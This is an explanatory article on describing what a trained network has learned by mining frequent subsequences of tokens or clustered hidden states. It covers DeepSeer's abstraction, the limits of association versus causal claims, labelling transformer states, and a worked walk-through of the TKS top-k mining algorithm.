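# Mining frequent subsequences to describe what a model has learned

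## What it means to describe a model by its frequent patterns

Frequent-pattern description is a way of summarising what a neural network has learned from text or other sequences. An analyst runs the training data through the network, treats each input (or the network's internal record of it) as a sequence, counts the short patterns that recur across many sequences, and takes the most common ones as the summary. The method is part of interpretability research, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, and its counting tools come from data mining, the search for regularities in large databases.

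The clearest published case comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepSeer*. DeepSeer is an interactive tool for inspecting one family of networks, and the paper demonstrates it on a classifier that sorts comments by tone, with "negative" standing for toxic. The training set holds 92,062 positive sentences and 7,938 negative ones. An invented developer, Alice, wants to know why the classifier scores 95% on its training data and only 89% on test data. (A program that answered "positive" every time would score 92% on the training data, so the 95% is less impressive than it sounds.)

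The tool gives Alice a list of recurring patterns, including "stupid enough to", "more fake news" and "hypocrisy". A separate list, drawn from sentences the classifier got wrong, contains runs of punctuation such as "!!!" and "???". Alice concludes that the classifier has learned a false link between punctuation and tone, and plans to remove the punctuation from the training data.

Alice may well be right, but going from a list of counts to a conclusion about what drives the classifier's output takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

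### Why summarise the whole model

Many tools for explaining a classifier work on one prediction at a time. LIME, a widely used one, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near a single input and scores each word by its importance there. This helps a developer examine one puzzling sentence, but it scales badly. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes a project with millions of inputs, too many for anyone to examine the explanations one by one, so its method looks for patterns across the explanations. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche, 2026) likewise distinguishes local explanations, which clarify individual predictions, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour across its whole range of inputs.

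Developers seem to want both global and local explanations. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 197 developers in which 61% of responses mentioned the importance of global explanations and 65% considered local ones important. In the DeepSeer team's study, 14 people used DeepSeer and 14 used LIME, and only two of the LIME users managed to describe the model's overall behaviour. The comparison is a little unfair, because LIME was not designed for this purpose, as the team acknowledges.

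A global summary is harder to check than a local one because it has to hold across many inputs. Koriche defines a global explanation as a small set of input features and scores it by the probability that the classifier gives the same label to a random input and to another random input that agrees with it on those features. A list of frequent patterns has no such score, because patterns are selected by how often they occur, which doesn't measure their effect on the output.

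### The basic terms

A text classifier reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alice's classifier receives "hypocrisy" as the tokens "hypo", "cri" and "sy". A sequence is an ordered list of items, such as the tokens of one comment. A sequence database is the collection of sequences that the analyst mines, for example one sequence per training sentence.

A subsequence consists of items that occur in a given order within a sequence, with other items allowed in between. Take three invented comments:

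- A: he is stupid enough to believe it
- B: stupid people never learn to listen
- C: smart enough to know better

The pattern "stupid", then "to", is a subsequence of A and B, but the unbroken phrase "stupid to" occurs in none of the three. "Enough to" occurs in A and C both as a subsequence and as an unbroken phrase. An analyst can also set a gap limit, the greatest distance allowed between consecutive items of a pattern. With a limit of two positions, "stupid", then "to", still matches A, where the words are two positions apart, but no longer matches B, where they are four apart.

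The support of a pattern is the number, or the share, of sequences in the database that contain it at least once. "Stupid", then "to", appears in two of the three comments, so its support is 2, or two thirds. A comment that repeated the pattern five times would still count once. In *A Survey of Sequential Pattern Mining*, Fournier-Viger, Lin and colleagues (2017) call the number absolute support and the share relative support. Papers differ on which one they mean by "support" alone.

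DeepSeer works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The memory is the hidden state, a vector of numbers that the network updates at every token:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, h_{t−1} is the hidden state before it, and f is the function the network has learned. After reading "he is stupid", a recurrent network holds one vector that depends on all three words and their order. That vector has 256 entries in the models Wang and colleagues built for their user study.

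A recurrent classifier normally computes its answer from only the last hidden state. Feeding an earlier hidden state through the same output layer gives the running prediction, which is the answer the model would give if the text stopped there. In one comment that Alice inspects, the running prediction is negative at the words "ugly head" and turns positive after the word "quarters". The model's final answer is positive, which is incorrect.

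### From shop tills to classifiers

Before the counting problem was applied to neural networks, Agrawal and Srikant posed it for retailers in *Mining Sequential Patterns* (1995). Retailers had begun to collect huge records of purchases through bar codes. Each customer's transactions, in time order, form one sequence. In their example of a pattern, customers rent "Star Wars", then "Empire Strikes Back", then "Return of the Jedi". The rentals need not be consecutive, and a customer who repeats the pattern still counts only once towards its support.

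Agrawal and Srikant wanted to find all the common patterns in a database. They distinguished this from earlier work in artificial intelligence, which had tried to discover the rule that generates a sequence and use it to predict how the sequence continues. Their patterns describe what customers did but don't explain why.

For a given database and minimum support, there is exactly one correct list of frequent subsequences, and Fournier-Viger and colleagues point out that algorithms differ only in how fast they find it. Their survey also states the assumption behind the method, which is that frequent subsequences are interesting to the user. That assumption is often good enough for a shopkeeper deciding what to put on offer, but anyone using the patterns to explain a model has to justify it.

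By 2017 the survey's list of applications included text, with each sentence treated as a sequence of words. *Finding Shortcuts to a black-box model using Frequent Sequence Mining* (Smit, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, mined the training claims of a fact-checking model for phrases that could serve as a global explanation of the model. Avishek Anand, one of Smit's supervisors, also co-authored *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024), which added a test of whether the phrases cause the predictions. DeepSeer, from a separate group, applied the mining inside the network.

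### Three things one can mine

These projects do not all count the same thing, and the choice decides what the resulting list can describe.

One option is to mine the training text together with the labels that people gave it. This doesn't use the model, so two models with the same training set would get the same description even if they had opposite faults.

Alice makes this mistake without noticing. She suspects the word "quarters", finds it in 27 positive training sentences and 1 negative one, and infers that the model may have learned to associate it with a positive tone. But people wrote those labels, so the counts don't show what the model learned. They are weak evidence even about the data, because 27 out of 28 is 96% and the training set is already 92% positive. If "quarters" had no bearing on tone, at least 27 of 28 sentences containing it would still be positive about one time in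 three. The change in the running prediction at "quarters" is better evidence because it comes from the model, though only from a single sentence.

A second option is to keep the text and replace the human labels with the model's own predictions. Smit reports both versions using confidence, the share of sequences containing a pattern that also have a given label or prediction. Every training claim that contained "does not have" had the human label "refuted", a confidence of 100%. On claims containing the phrase, the fact-checking model predicted "refuted" 85% of the time. For "there is a" and the label "supported", the figures are 100% and 90%. So the model departs from these two patterns in its training data in 10% to 15% of cases, which the human labels alone would not show.

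The base rate matters here too. Only 27% of the claims in the dataset are refuted, so 85% is far above what one would expect by default. The 90% for "there is a" looks much less unusual, because 73% of the claims are supported.

An analyst can also use predictions to study a model's mistakes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) look for combinations of tokens that separate a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

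The remaining option is to mine the model's internal states as it reads the text. DeepSeer groups similar hidden states into 40 numbered clusters, called abstract states, and records each sentence as a trace, the list of cluster numbers the model passed through. Mining these traces for frequent pieces can group phrases that have no words in common. "Hypocrisy" follows the same path through the clusters as "suck it up", which occurs in 12 training sentences, "ignorant of", which occurs in 6, and "suck and blow", which occurs in 4. In a set of 100,000 sentences, none of those three phrases would rank high by frequency, but their shared path has the combined support of all of them.

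A hidden state depends on everything the network has read so far, so the same phrase may leave different traces in different sentences, and a phrase that is common in the text may not produce a common trace. Traces reflect the model more directly than text does, but they depend on clusters that the analyst constructs, and a different number of clusters would give different patterns.

### Five claims about a pattern

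When someone presents a frequent pattern as part of what a model has learned, the statement could mean any of five things. They run from weakest to strongest:

1. The pattern is frequent in the data. A count over the training sequences settles this.
2. The pattern is frequent in the model's traces. The analyst has to run the model over the data, label its hidden states and count again.
3. The pattern goes together with certain outputs. This takes a comparison between the model's predictions on inputs that contain the pattern and its predictions in general.
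4. The model relies on the pattern, meaning that its output depends on it. Here the analyst needs an experiment that changes the pattern, holds the rest of the input fixed and records whether the output changes.
5. The pattern is a learned rule, a regularity that the model relies on and applies to new inputs in general. The experiment has to give the same result on inputs that played no part in finding the pattern, including inputs of other kinds.

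Claim 1 is easy to establish but not very informative by itself. The most frequent words in Smit's fact-checking data are "and", "the", "is" and "a", with supports between 57% and 78%. They appear in both supported and refuted claims, and Smit set them aside as neutral.

Not every project makes all five claims. DISCO doesn't use hidden states, so it skips claim 2 and goes from frequent phrases to phrases associated with predictions, then to a test of cause. On SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled for sentiment, Zhang and colleagues found 125 frequent phrases. Of these, 67 were associated with the predictions of their model (BERT, a transformer, which processes all the tokens of a text at once), but only 17 of the 67 passed the causal test, in which the researchers intervened. On MultiRC, where each input pairs a question with a document, 127 of 130 passed. An analyst who stopped at claim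 3 could not have known whether most of the associated phrases would pass the causal test.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why association cannot replace the test. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder (association, intervention and counterfactual) and argue that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. For example, an analyst may be able to predict from the activations at one layer of a language model whether it will refuse a request. This doesn't establish that the layer computes the refusal, since something earlier in the network could be producing both the activations and the refusal. Claims 1 to 3 are all on the lowest rung, association, however large the counts behind them.

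Claim 4 requires an intervention. The top rung of Pearl's causal ladder concerns what would have happened for one particular input, so it does not match claim 5, which is about inputs in general.

The gap between claims 4 and 5 is easy to overlook because a successful intervention seems conclusive. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues' results support the claim that changing the activations changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not the claim that the effect extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts people write to get around a model's refusals.

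Using DISCO's causal test, Zhang and colleagues identified the phrase "this film" as a cause of positive predictions in a model trained on SST-2 and of negative predictions in a different model trained on a set of film reviews. The phrase itself expresses no opinion. Each finding is about one model and one collection of text, and an analyst would have to test it on reviews from elsewhere before calling it a rule.

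## Turning hidden states into sequences of labels

Frequent subsequence mining needs items that recur. The word "stupid" recurs across thousands of comments, but a network almost never produces exactly the same hidden state twice. Researchers therefore group similar hidden states under one label, a step called state abstraction, so that the miner can count the labels.

### The procedure in DeepSeer

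Wang and colleagues first run every training sentence through the finished network and save the hidden state, a vector, after each token. If the comments average 30 tokens and each vector has 256 entries, 100,000 comments give three million vectors, or 768 million numbers. All the vectors go into one pool, so the next two steps don't use which sentence a vector came from or which vectors came before it.

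The second step is principal component analysis (PCA), which shortens each vector while keeping as much of the variation between vectors as possible. Imagine a network whose hidden states have only two entries, which nearly always rise and fall together: (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9), (3, 3.0). On a graph these points lie close to a diagonal line, and the position along that line describes each point almost as well as the two original numbers. PCA finds the diagonal, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variation, and so on. For a hidden state h, the shortened vector is

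z = Wᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the average of all the recorded hidden states and the columns of W are the directions that PCA keeps. DeepSeer keeps 20.

PCA does not use the network's output, so it can keep directions in which the vectors vary a lot but that do not affect the prediction, and drop directions with little variation that the prediction depends on.

The third step groups the shortened vectors with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats them as a set of overlapping clouds. Each cloud has a centre, a spread (possibly wider in some directions than in others) and a weight, which is roughly the share of vectors that belong to it. The fitting procedure starts from a rough guess and then alternates between two calculations. It works out how probable it is that each vector came from each cloud, and then it moves and reshapes the clouds to suit the vectors they probably produced. When the fit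 stops improving, each vector gets the number of its most probable cloud:

label(z) = the j that maximises π_j · N(z; m_j, S_j)

Here π_j is the weight of cloud j, m_j its centre, S_j its spread, and N the bell-shaped (normal) density. DeepSeer uses 40 clouds. With the default settings of scikit-learn, the Python library that Wang and colleagues used, fitting them means estimating 9,239 numbers, which isn't many when there are millions of vectors.

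The most probable cloud is not always the nearest one. Suppose two clouds have equal weights, with A centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and B centred at 4 with a standard deviation of 2. A vector at 1.8 is nearer to A, but B is more likely to be its source, by 58% to 42%. K-means, a simpler and very common clustering method, uses only distance and would label the vector A. Both methods give each vector a single label. Even when that label is the most probable cloud, a vector that belongs to B with 58% probability gets the same label as one that belongs to B with 99.9% probability, and the difference is lost before mining starts.

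The last step is to write down each sentence's labels in order, which gives its trace. For example, the three tokens of "hypocrisy" in Alice's classifier become 13 → 9 → 9.

### Grids and automata

DeepSeer adapts a scheme from *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019), a framework for testing recurrent networks. *DeepStellar* also starts with PCA, but then cuts each of the k remaining dimensions into m equal intervals. This divides the space into a grid of m^k cells, each of which is an abstract state.

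The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of dimensions and intervals. For one speech recogniser, three dimensions with five intervals each gave 125 cells, of which the training recordings reached 107. Six dimensions with ten intervals each gave a million cells, of which the recordings reached 65,550. With 40 intervals for each of the six dimensions, the recordings reached 15.8 million cells. A grid on DeepSeer's 20 dimensions with only five intervals each would have about 95 trillion cells, and a diagram showing even a thousandth of a percent of them would be unreadable.

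Wang and colleagues had a second reason to give up the grid. Its edges are the lowest and highest values in the training data, so a new input can produce a vector that falls outside it and gets no label. Du and colleagues made use of this in testing. They wanted inputs that push a network into regions it never visited in training, and they measured how far outside the familiar cells a set of tests went. A mixture model has the opposite weakness, because it labels every vector, even one far from all 40 clouds. An analyst can still detect unfamiliar vectors by checking how probable each one is under the whole mixture and marking the very improbable ones as unknown.

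Both schemes descend from automata extraction, which tries to replace a recurrent network with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, trace it back to work from 1992 that divided the hidden space into cells and work from 1996 that clustered it. They consider the need to partition the hidden space a limitation of this line of work. Their own method treats the network as a black box, using only its outputs. It feeds the network many combinations of string beginnings and endings, puts the outputs in a table, and factors the table to get a weighted automaton. This avoids having to choose clusters, but a weighted automaton updates a vector of weights as it reads, so it doesn't give each token a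 single label that a pattern miner could count.

More recent extraction work still clusters hidden states. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) describes running k-means on them, followed by a repair step. Two other clustering algorithms showed no clear benefit. Sometimes the same input symbol leads from two hidden states in one cluster to different clusters or different outputs. The intended kind of automaton doesn't allow this, so the method tries to split the cluster. DeepSeer has no such step, although such a conflict is a useful sign that one label covers hidden states that the network treats differently.

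### What the agreement figures establish

To check whether 40 labels represent the network well, Wang and colleagues measured how often the abstracted model and the original network give the same final answer. They tested the toxicity classifier and two others, one that classifies Quora questions as sincere or insincere and one that sorts AG News articles into four topics. The last two columns below show how often the abstracted model gives a different answer from the network and how often the network is wrong.

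| Task | Classes | Agreement on test data | Disagreement | Network's own test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2 | 99.88% | 0.12% | 11% |
| Quora | 2 | 97.04% | 2.96% | 10.93% |
| AG News | 4 | 85.59% | 14.41% | 12.32% |

Agreement rose with the number of abstract states but changed little above 40. This was one reason for choosing 40, and the other was to keep the diagram readable.

In the Toxic dataset, about 92% of the training labels are positive and the network matches them 95% of the time, so between 87% and 97% of its predictions on the training data must be positive. A baseline that always answered "positive" would therefore agree with the network on at least 87% of training sentences. DeepSeer's agreement on the training data, also 99.88%, is far above that, so its labels do carry information about the final answer. Wang and colleagues don't report the class balance for Quora,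 so the 97% figure there is hard to judge.

The abstracted model agrees with the network least often on AG News, but this may be the more impressive result, because with four topics of similar size a constant guess would agree only about a quarter of the time. It is also the most worrying result for anyone who wants to study the network's mistakes, because the abstracted model disagrees with the network on 14.4% of test articles, more than the 12.3% that the network gets wrong.

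All of these figures concern the last label in the trace, but patterns come from the whole trace. In a two-class problem, getting the last label right can be fairly easy. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *MEME*, clustered the hidden states of two recurrent networks, one predicting room occupancy from sensor readings and the other predicting deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Two clusters were enough to line up with the two possible answers. High agreement in such a problem shows that the clusters fall on the correct side of one boundary, but it is little evidence that the distinctions among the other labels are real.

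DeepSeer's abstraction also can't run without the network. The algorithm returns the fitted PCA and the fitted mixture but no rule for moving from one state to the next, so it can only label vectors that the network has already computed. Kazhdan and colleagues ran a harder test, in which their extracted model processed whole sequences without the network. For each cluster, they trained a small classifier to predict the next cluster from the next input. On the hospital task, the extracted model agreed with the network 87.5% of the time when the classifiers were decision trees and 91.7% when they were small neural networks. These two versions were 79.7% and 82.3% accurate, respectively, compared with 85.5% for the network.

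The intermediate labels seem less reliable in DeepSeer's own display than one would expect from the 99.88% figure. State 39, which Alice finds linked to "stupid" and "idiot", is shown with 39,948 negative running predictions and 5,046 positive ones. If those are the predictions made while the network is in state 39, labelling the state "negative" is wrong about one time in nine.

An analyst could run this comparison for all 40 states, checking at each token whether the state's usual prediction matches the network's running prediction. The conflict check from automata extraction is just as easy to run. For example, the analyst could find every time the network reads "fake" in state 13 and count how often it moves to the same next state. Some conflicts are inevitable for vectors near a cluster boundary, but if half of the moves conflict, a pattern that runs through state 13 probably mixes several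 different things.

### How the choices change the patterns

Every support count in the mining step depends on the number of clusters. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 traces contain state 13 and later state 9, so the pattern 13 → 9 has a support of 120. The analyst then refits with one more cluster, and state 9 splits into 9a and 9b. Of the 120 traces, 70 have only 9a after 13, 40 have only 9b, and 10 have both, so the two new patterns have supports of 80 and 50. With a minimum support of 100, the analyst would have kept the original pattern but would discard both new ones, even though the network and the data have not changed. Longer patterns can split into more versions. The pattern 13 → 9 → 9 splits into four, and a pattern with state 9 three times after 13 splits into eight.

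Merging clusters can raise a pattern's support but never lower it. If 13 → 9 has a support of 120, 13 → 4 has a support of 90, and 30 traces contain both, then merging states 9 and 4 gives one pattern with a support of 180. With a single cluster, every trace repeats one label, so every sentence with at least five tokens counts toward the support of the five-label pattern. Supports from a 40-state model and a 60-state model are therefore not comparable, and a high support may only mean that the clusters are coarse.

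The agreement curve is flat above 40 states, so it can't be used to choose between 40, 50 and 60 clusters, even though each would give a different list of patterns.

Du and colleagues' speech results show that labels can be too fine as well as too coarse. They altered recordings slightly, then measured the correlation between how similar the sets of visited states were and how much the transcripts differed. A strongly negative correlation means the labels track something that matters to the output. For the recogniser above, the correlation was −0.25 with 26 abstract states, −0.54 with 65,550, and only −0.06 with 15.8 million, where the states are so small that similar inputs seldom share them. The best of these sizes is far above 40, but the task was to compare recordings, and a person didn't have to read the states.

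The clusters can also vary by chance, because the result of fitting a Gaussian mixture can depend on its starting point. Wang and colleagues changed only the number of components from scikit-learn's defaults, which fit the mixture once from a partly random start with no fixed seed. Repeating the procedure on the same network may therefore give different clusters. Even identical clusters could be numbered differently, so state 9 in one run might be state 31 in the next.

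Comparing patterns by the sentences that contain them avoids the numbering problem. If a pattern covers 100 sentences in the first run, the analyst finds the pattern in the second run whose sentences overlap most with those. If that pattern also covers 100 sentences and the two share 80, the overlap is 80 of the 120 sentences that contain either pattern, or 67%. Repeating this over ten seeds would show which patterns are stable, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. A pattern that appears in only two of ten runs is hard to describe as something the network learned.

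Tokenisation is easier to overlook because it happens before the text reaches the network. "Hypocrisy" has three labels, 13 → 9 → 9, only because the tokeniser cuts it into three pieces. With a tokeniser that kept the word whole, the network would have one hidden state for it, and so one label. The tokeniser can't be changed afterwards without training a new network. The first label follows the fragment "hypo", which could just as well begin "hypothesis", so it would be a mistake to read state 13 as part of the concept of hypocrisy.

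It also means that patterns of equal length can match quite different units of text. "Hypocrisy" and "suck it up" share a path of three labels, but one is a single word and the other is a phrase. A gap limit of two positions may allow a gap of two whole words in one sentence and two pieces of the same word in another. Anyone reading the patterns should always look at the matching text with the token boundaries marked.

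### Why transformers don't fit, and what researchers do instead

A trace is a reasonable summary of a recurrent network's progress because the hidden state is all that the network carries forward. Most current language models are transformers, which have no such single vector. Each layer computes a token's vector using the vectors of many other tokens, so the vector at one position doesn't determine the next. There is also much more to label. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) counts 131,072 numbers for a single token in Llama-7b, a fairly small language model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each.

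Wang and colleagues suggest treating the output of each layer as a state, so that transitions run between layers instead of between words. They reason that a transformer processes all the words at once, so they cannot tie a word to a hidden state. The proposal would work, but frequent patterns would then describe stages of processing rather than phrases, and every input to Llama-7b would have a trace of 32 labels, whatever its length. If vectors from different layers differ systematically, the clusters might show little more than which layer each vector came from.

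The reason they give is also too strong. A transformer does produce a vector for every token at every layer, and in causal language models that vector depends only on the text up to that token. Most later work labels those vectors. Song and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DeepSeer, reduce the vectors' dimension with PCA and then group them with a grid, a Gaussian mixture or k-means. *PoLLMgraph* (2024), a paper on detecting false statements, uses the same two steps with a grid or a Gaussian mixture.

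The choice of settings matters even more here. Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations and tested whether the transitions between labels differed for normal and abnormal inputs. The difference was statistically significant in only 20% of the combinations for false answers by the model Alpaca-7b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and in 64% for faulty code by CodeLlama on one programming benchmark. An analyst who tried only one combination on TruthfulQA would most likely have concluded that the labels were uninformative. Song and colleagues also propose checks beyond agreement on the final answer, including how many states in the test data never occurred in training and how easily a tiny change to a hidden state changes its label.

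Scale is a further difficulty. Wei, Wu and Sun (2025), in *ReGA*, point out that LUNA needed from hundreds to millions of abstract states, and they argue that a large language model's hidden space is too big for one set of states to cover every purpose. They therefore choose a purpose first, in this case safety. They collect safe and harmful requests, take the hidden states from a middle layer, keep the 8 to 64 directions along which those states vary most, and then cluster. This produces a smaller set of labels that is more useful for safety but can't reveal patterns about anything else.

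Other projects label larger units of text. *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) treats each line of a language model's written reasoning as one step, averages the hidden states of its tokens, and clusters the averages into 200 groups with k-means. The hidden states come from 90% of the way through the network (layer 58 of 64 in the largest model). Some groups are easy to name, such as those for multiplications, additions, and lines that begin with "Wait". A whole answer becomes a sequence of a few dozen labels, which is convenient to mine.

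Minegishi and colleagues found that reasoning models return to an earlier label about five times per answer, much more often than ordinary models do. The count depends partly on the number of clusters, since an answer with more steps than clusters has to repeat a label. A repeat also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is rechecking its work. Their 14-billion-parameter model repeated a label in every answer to a set of competition problems, which they attribute partly to the model switching between languages.

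The meaning of the labels depends on what is clustered. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) also labels reasoning steps with k-means, but it first reduces the table of dot products between the token vectors in the steps so far to its eigenvalues, which describe how the vectors are spread out. Rotating all the vectors together leaves these eigenvalues unchanged, so two steps about different things can get the same label if their vectors are arranged in the same shape. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses similar spectral summaries and then names each cluster by reading its texts, giving clear names such as "detailed option evaluation". But a person can usually find a name for a group of texts, so a good name is weak evidence that the model treats the group as one thing.

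The other main source of labels is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features respond to recognisable content. Each token then has a set of active features instead of a single label. Mining methods for shop transactions can handle this directly, because one transaction can contain several products. *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal COT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation* (2025) instead assigns one label per token by clustering the feature vectors with k-means, then counts how often label i comes directly before label j in a collection of mathematics problems. These counts resemble the supports of two-item patterns with no gaps, except that they include every occurrence of a pair, whereas support counts each sequence at most once.

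According to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), standard sparse autoencoders compute each token's features independently of the features of earlier tokens, so the features don't explicitly show what the model carries forward. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues mathematically that the training objective assumes that features at different positions are independent and that the number of active features stays about constant throughout a text. When the number of relevant concepts grows with the context, the features can miss some of the temporal structure. Mining subsequences of these features would therefore mean looking for order in labels learned under the assumption that positions are independent.

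None of these projects can check its labels against the right answer, because nobody knows the true internal states of a language model. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic data. A hidden process moves between four states with known probabilities and emits one of six symbols at each step, and small transformers learn to predict the symbols. X then clusters the transformers' activations into four groups and measures how far the transitions between groups are from the true ones. A perfect match scores 0, and shuffled labels score between 0.35 and 0.38.

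The clusters scored 0.114 (lower is better) when the symbols were highly informative about the hidden state, 0.221 when they were moderately informative, and 0.360, no better than chance, when they were nearly uninformative. A sparse autoencoder did not improve the recovery. The transformers' predictions were close to the theoretical best in all three conditions, so good predictions don't guarantee that clustering will recover meaningful states. DeepSeer's agreement figures don't show whether its states are meaningful either.

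X also replaced the activation at one position with the centre of a chosen cluster and measured the distance between the resulting output and the output the true state would produce. In the easy condition the distance fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right cluster and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one, so those labels corresponded to something the transformer uses. However, an untrained transformer gave almost the same transition score as the trained one in that condition, 0.120 against 0.114. Random weights still pass on information about the recent symbols, and clustering finds it when the symbols are informative enough. In the moderate condition training did help, 0.221 against 0.271. These are tiny models on artificial data, but it is easy to run the same labelling on an untrained copy of another network, and any pattern that also appears there is suspect.

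## Finding the k most frequent subsequences

Once every training sentence has a trace, the analyst has to find the patterns that recur across the traces. This is hard because the analyst doesn't know in advance which patterns to count. With 40 labels, there are about 105 million possible patterns of one to five items, and most are too rare to be worth examining.

### The rule that makes the search possible

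The search depends on one fact about support. Let sup(p) be the number of traces that contain a pattern p. If p is a subsequence of q, then

sup(p) ≥ sup(q)

Any trace that contains A → B → C also contains A → B, so extending a pattern can never raise its support. Data miners call this the Apriori property.

If 13 → 9 occurs in too few traces to be of interest, so do all 65,640 longer patterns of up to five items that begin with it, and an algorithm can skip them without counting any. The alternative is to list every subsequence. Fournier-Viger and colleagues note in their 2017 survey that a sequence of q items can have up to 2^q − 1 distinct subsequences, which is more than a billion for a trace of 30 labels.

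Four short traces are enough to show how the search works:

- T1: A B C
- T2: A C B C
- T3: A B
- T4: B C

They contain 13 different patterns.

| Support | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 4 | B |
| 3 | A, C, A → B, B → C |
| 2 | A → C, A → B → C |
| 1 | C → B, C → C, A → C → B, A → C → C, C → B → C, A → C → B → C |

An example this small is a good test for mining code, but hand counts can also be wrong. A table in the 2017 survey gives the pattern "a, then g" a support of 2, although only one of the survey's four example sequences contains it.

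### Choosing k instead of a threshold

Miners traditionally take a minimum support and return every pattern that reaches it. In the four traces, a minimum of 4 gives one pattern, 3 gives five, 2 gives seven and 1 gives all 13.

On real data the jumps can be enormous. Tzvetkov, Yan and Han point out in *TSP* (2003) that a single frequent sequence of 100 different items has 2^100 − 1 frequent subsequences. The miner may run for hours and return thousands of patterns if the minimum is too low, or return nothing if it is too high. To choose a good minimum, the analyst would need to know roughly how frequent the patterns are before mining them.

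Top-k mining takes a number of patterns, k, instead of a minimum support. It finds k patterns such that no omitted pattern has higher support than any pattern in the list. With k = 3, B ranks first in the four traces and the next four patterns tie at support 3, so a list that includes all the tied patterns has five entries.

Choosing k = 20 is easier than choosing a minimum support of, say, 1,350 traces, because a person can read 20 patterns. The list still has a support threshold, but the data now determine it. The 20th pattern might occur in 30,000 traces for one network and in 12 for another. An analyst who publishes such a list should give the support of its last entry so that readers can tell whether the list describes common or rare behaviour.

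### How TKS works

DeepSeer looks for possible buggy patterns with the algorithm TKS (Top-K Sequential pattern mining). Fournier-Viger, Gomariz and colleagues (*TKS*, 2013) built it from an older algorithm, SPAM. SPAM requires the user to set a minimum support, while TKS starts the minimum at zero and raises it during the search.

TKS reads the traces and writes down, for each label, a row of ones and zeros (a bit vector) with a 1 at every position where the label occurs. The four traces have 11 positions in total:

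```
      T1    T2     T3   T4
A     100   1000   10   00
B     010   0010   01   10
C     001   0101   00   01
```

To find the support of A → B, the algorithm first writes a 1 at every position after the first A in each trace and a 0 everywhere else, which gives 011 0111 01 00. It then compares this row with the row for B and keeps a 1 only where both rows have a 1, which gives 010 0010 01 00. Three traces contain a 1, so the support of A → B is 3.

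The new row marks where A → B ends in each trace, so the algorithm can extend it to A → B → C the same way, without rereading the traces. The rows are also small. For 100,000 comments of 30 tokens each, a row has three million bits (375 kilobytes), and the rows for 40 labels take 15 megabytes.

(TKS can also add a second item at the same position as the last one, which matters for shopping baskets. A trace with one label per token never needs this.)

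Once TKS has found k patterns, it uses the lowest support among them as the minimum support, since a pattern below it can no longer be among the top k. The minimum rises as better patterns replace weaker ones, so TKS can use the Apriori property to skip more of the search.

TKS needs to find frequent patterns early, so it always extends the pattern with the highest support first. When Fournier-Viger and colleagues removed this rule in the TKS paper, the program failed to finish on most of their datasets.

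The last part is the precedence map, a table of how many traces have a given label somewhere after another. For the four traces it reads:

| First label | Later label | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3 |
| A | C | 2 |
| B | C | 3 |
| C | B | 1 |
| C | C | 1 |

Before extending a pattern with a label x, TKS looks up x against every label already in the pattern. If any entry is below the current minimum, the extended pattern can't reach the minimum either, so TKS skips the calculation.

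With k = 3, TKS first counts the single labels and finds a support of 4 for B, 3 for A and 3 for C. It now has three patterns, so the minimum support rises to 3. TKS extends B first because it has the highest support. Only C ever comes after B, and B → C has support 3, so it joins the list. The list now has four patterns, but TKS keeps them all because B → C ties with A and C for the lowest support.

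TKS extends A next. In the map, C follows A in only two traces, so TKS skips A → C and calculates the support of A → B only. That support is 3, so A → B joins the list. The map entry for A and C also rules out A → B → C, because any trace with that pattern has a C after an A. The two possible extensions of C occur in one trace each. No patterns are left to extend, so the search ends with B, A, C, A → B and B → C.

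TKS did two bit-vector calculations in this search and would have needed eleven without the map. Building the map takes one extra pass over the traces, which is little work compared with the calculations it avoids when the vectors have millions of bits.

### Projection, and the speed tests

TSP, the earlier algorithm by Tzvetkov and colleagues, also starts with a very low minimum support and raises it, but finds extensions by projecting the database. To see what can follow A, it cuts off each trace after its first A and keeps the remainder. T1 leaves B C, T2 leaves C B C, T3 leaves B, and T4 drops out because it has no A. B appears in three remainders and C in two, so A → B has a support of 3 and A → C has a support of 2. To extend A → B, TSP cuts the remainders again after the first B. That leaves C, C and nothing, so A → B → C has a support of 2.

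Projection only considers patterns that exist in the data, while SPAM-style extension can waste time on patterns that don't, such as C → A in the four traces. However, projection reads the remaining traces again for every pattern it extends, which becomes slow when the same few labels fill long traces.

In the TKS paper, Fournier-Viger and colleagues compared the two algorithms on five datasets, using a computer with 1 GB of free memory. Three of the datasets were the text of the Bible, snake protein sequences, and records of clicks on a FIFA website. Times are in seconds.

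| Data | Sequences | Distinct items | Average length | TKS, k = 1000 | TSP, k = 1000 | TKS, k = 3000 | TSP, k = 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 36,369 | 13,905 | 21.6 | 16 | 88 | 65 | 227 |
| Snake | 163 | 20 | 60 | 1.1 | 19 | 1.8 | 55 |
| FIFA | 20,450 | 2,990 | 34.7 | 15 | 182 | 95 | out of memory |

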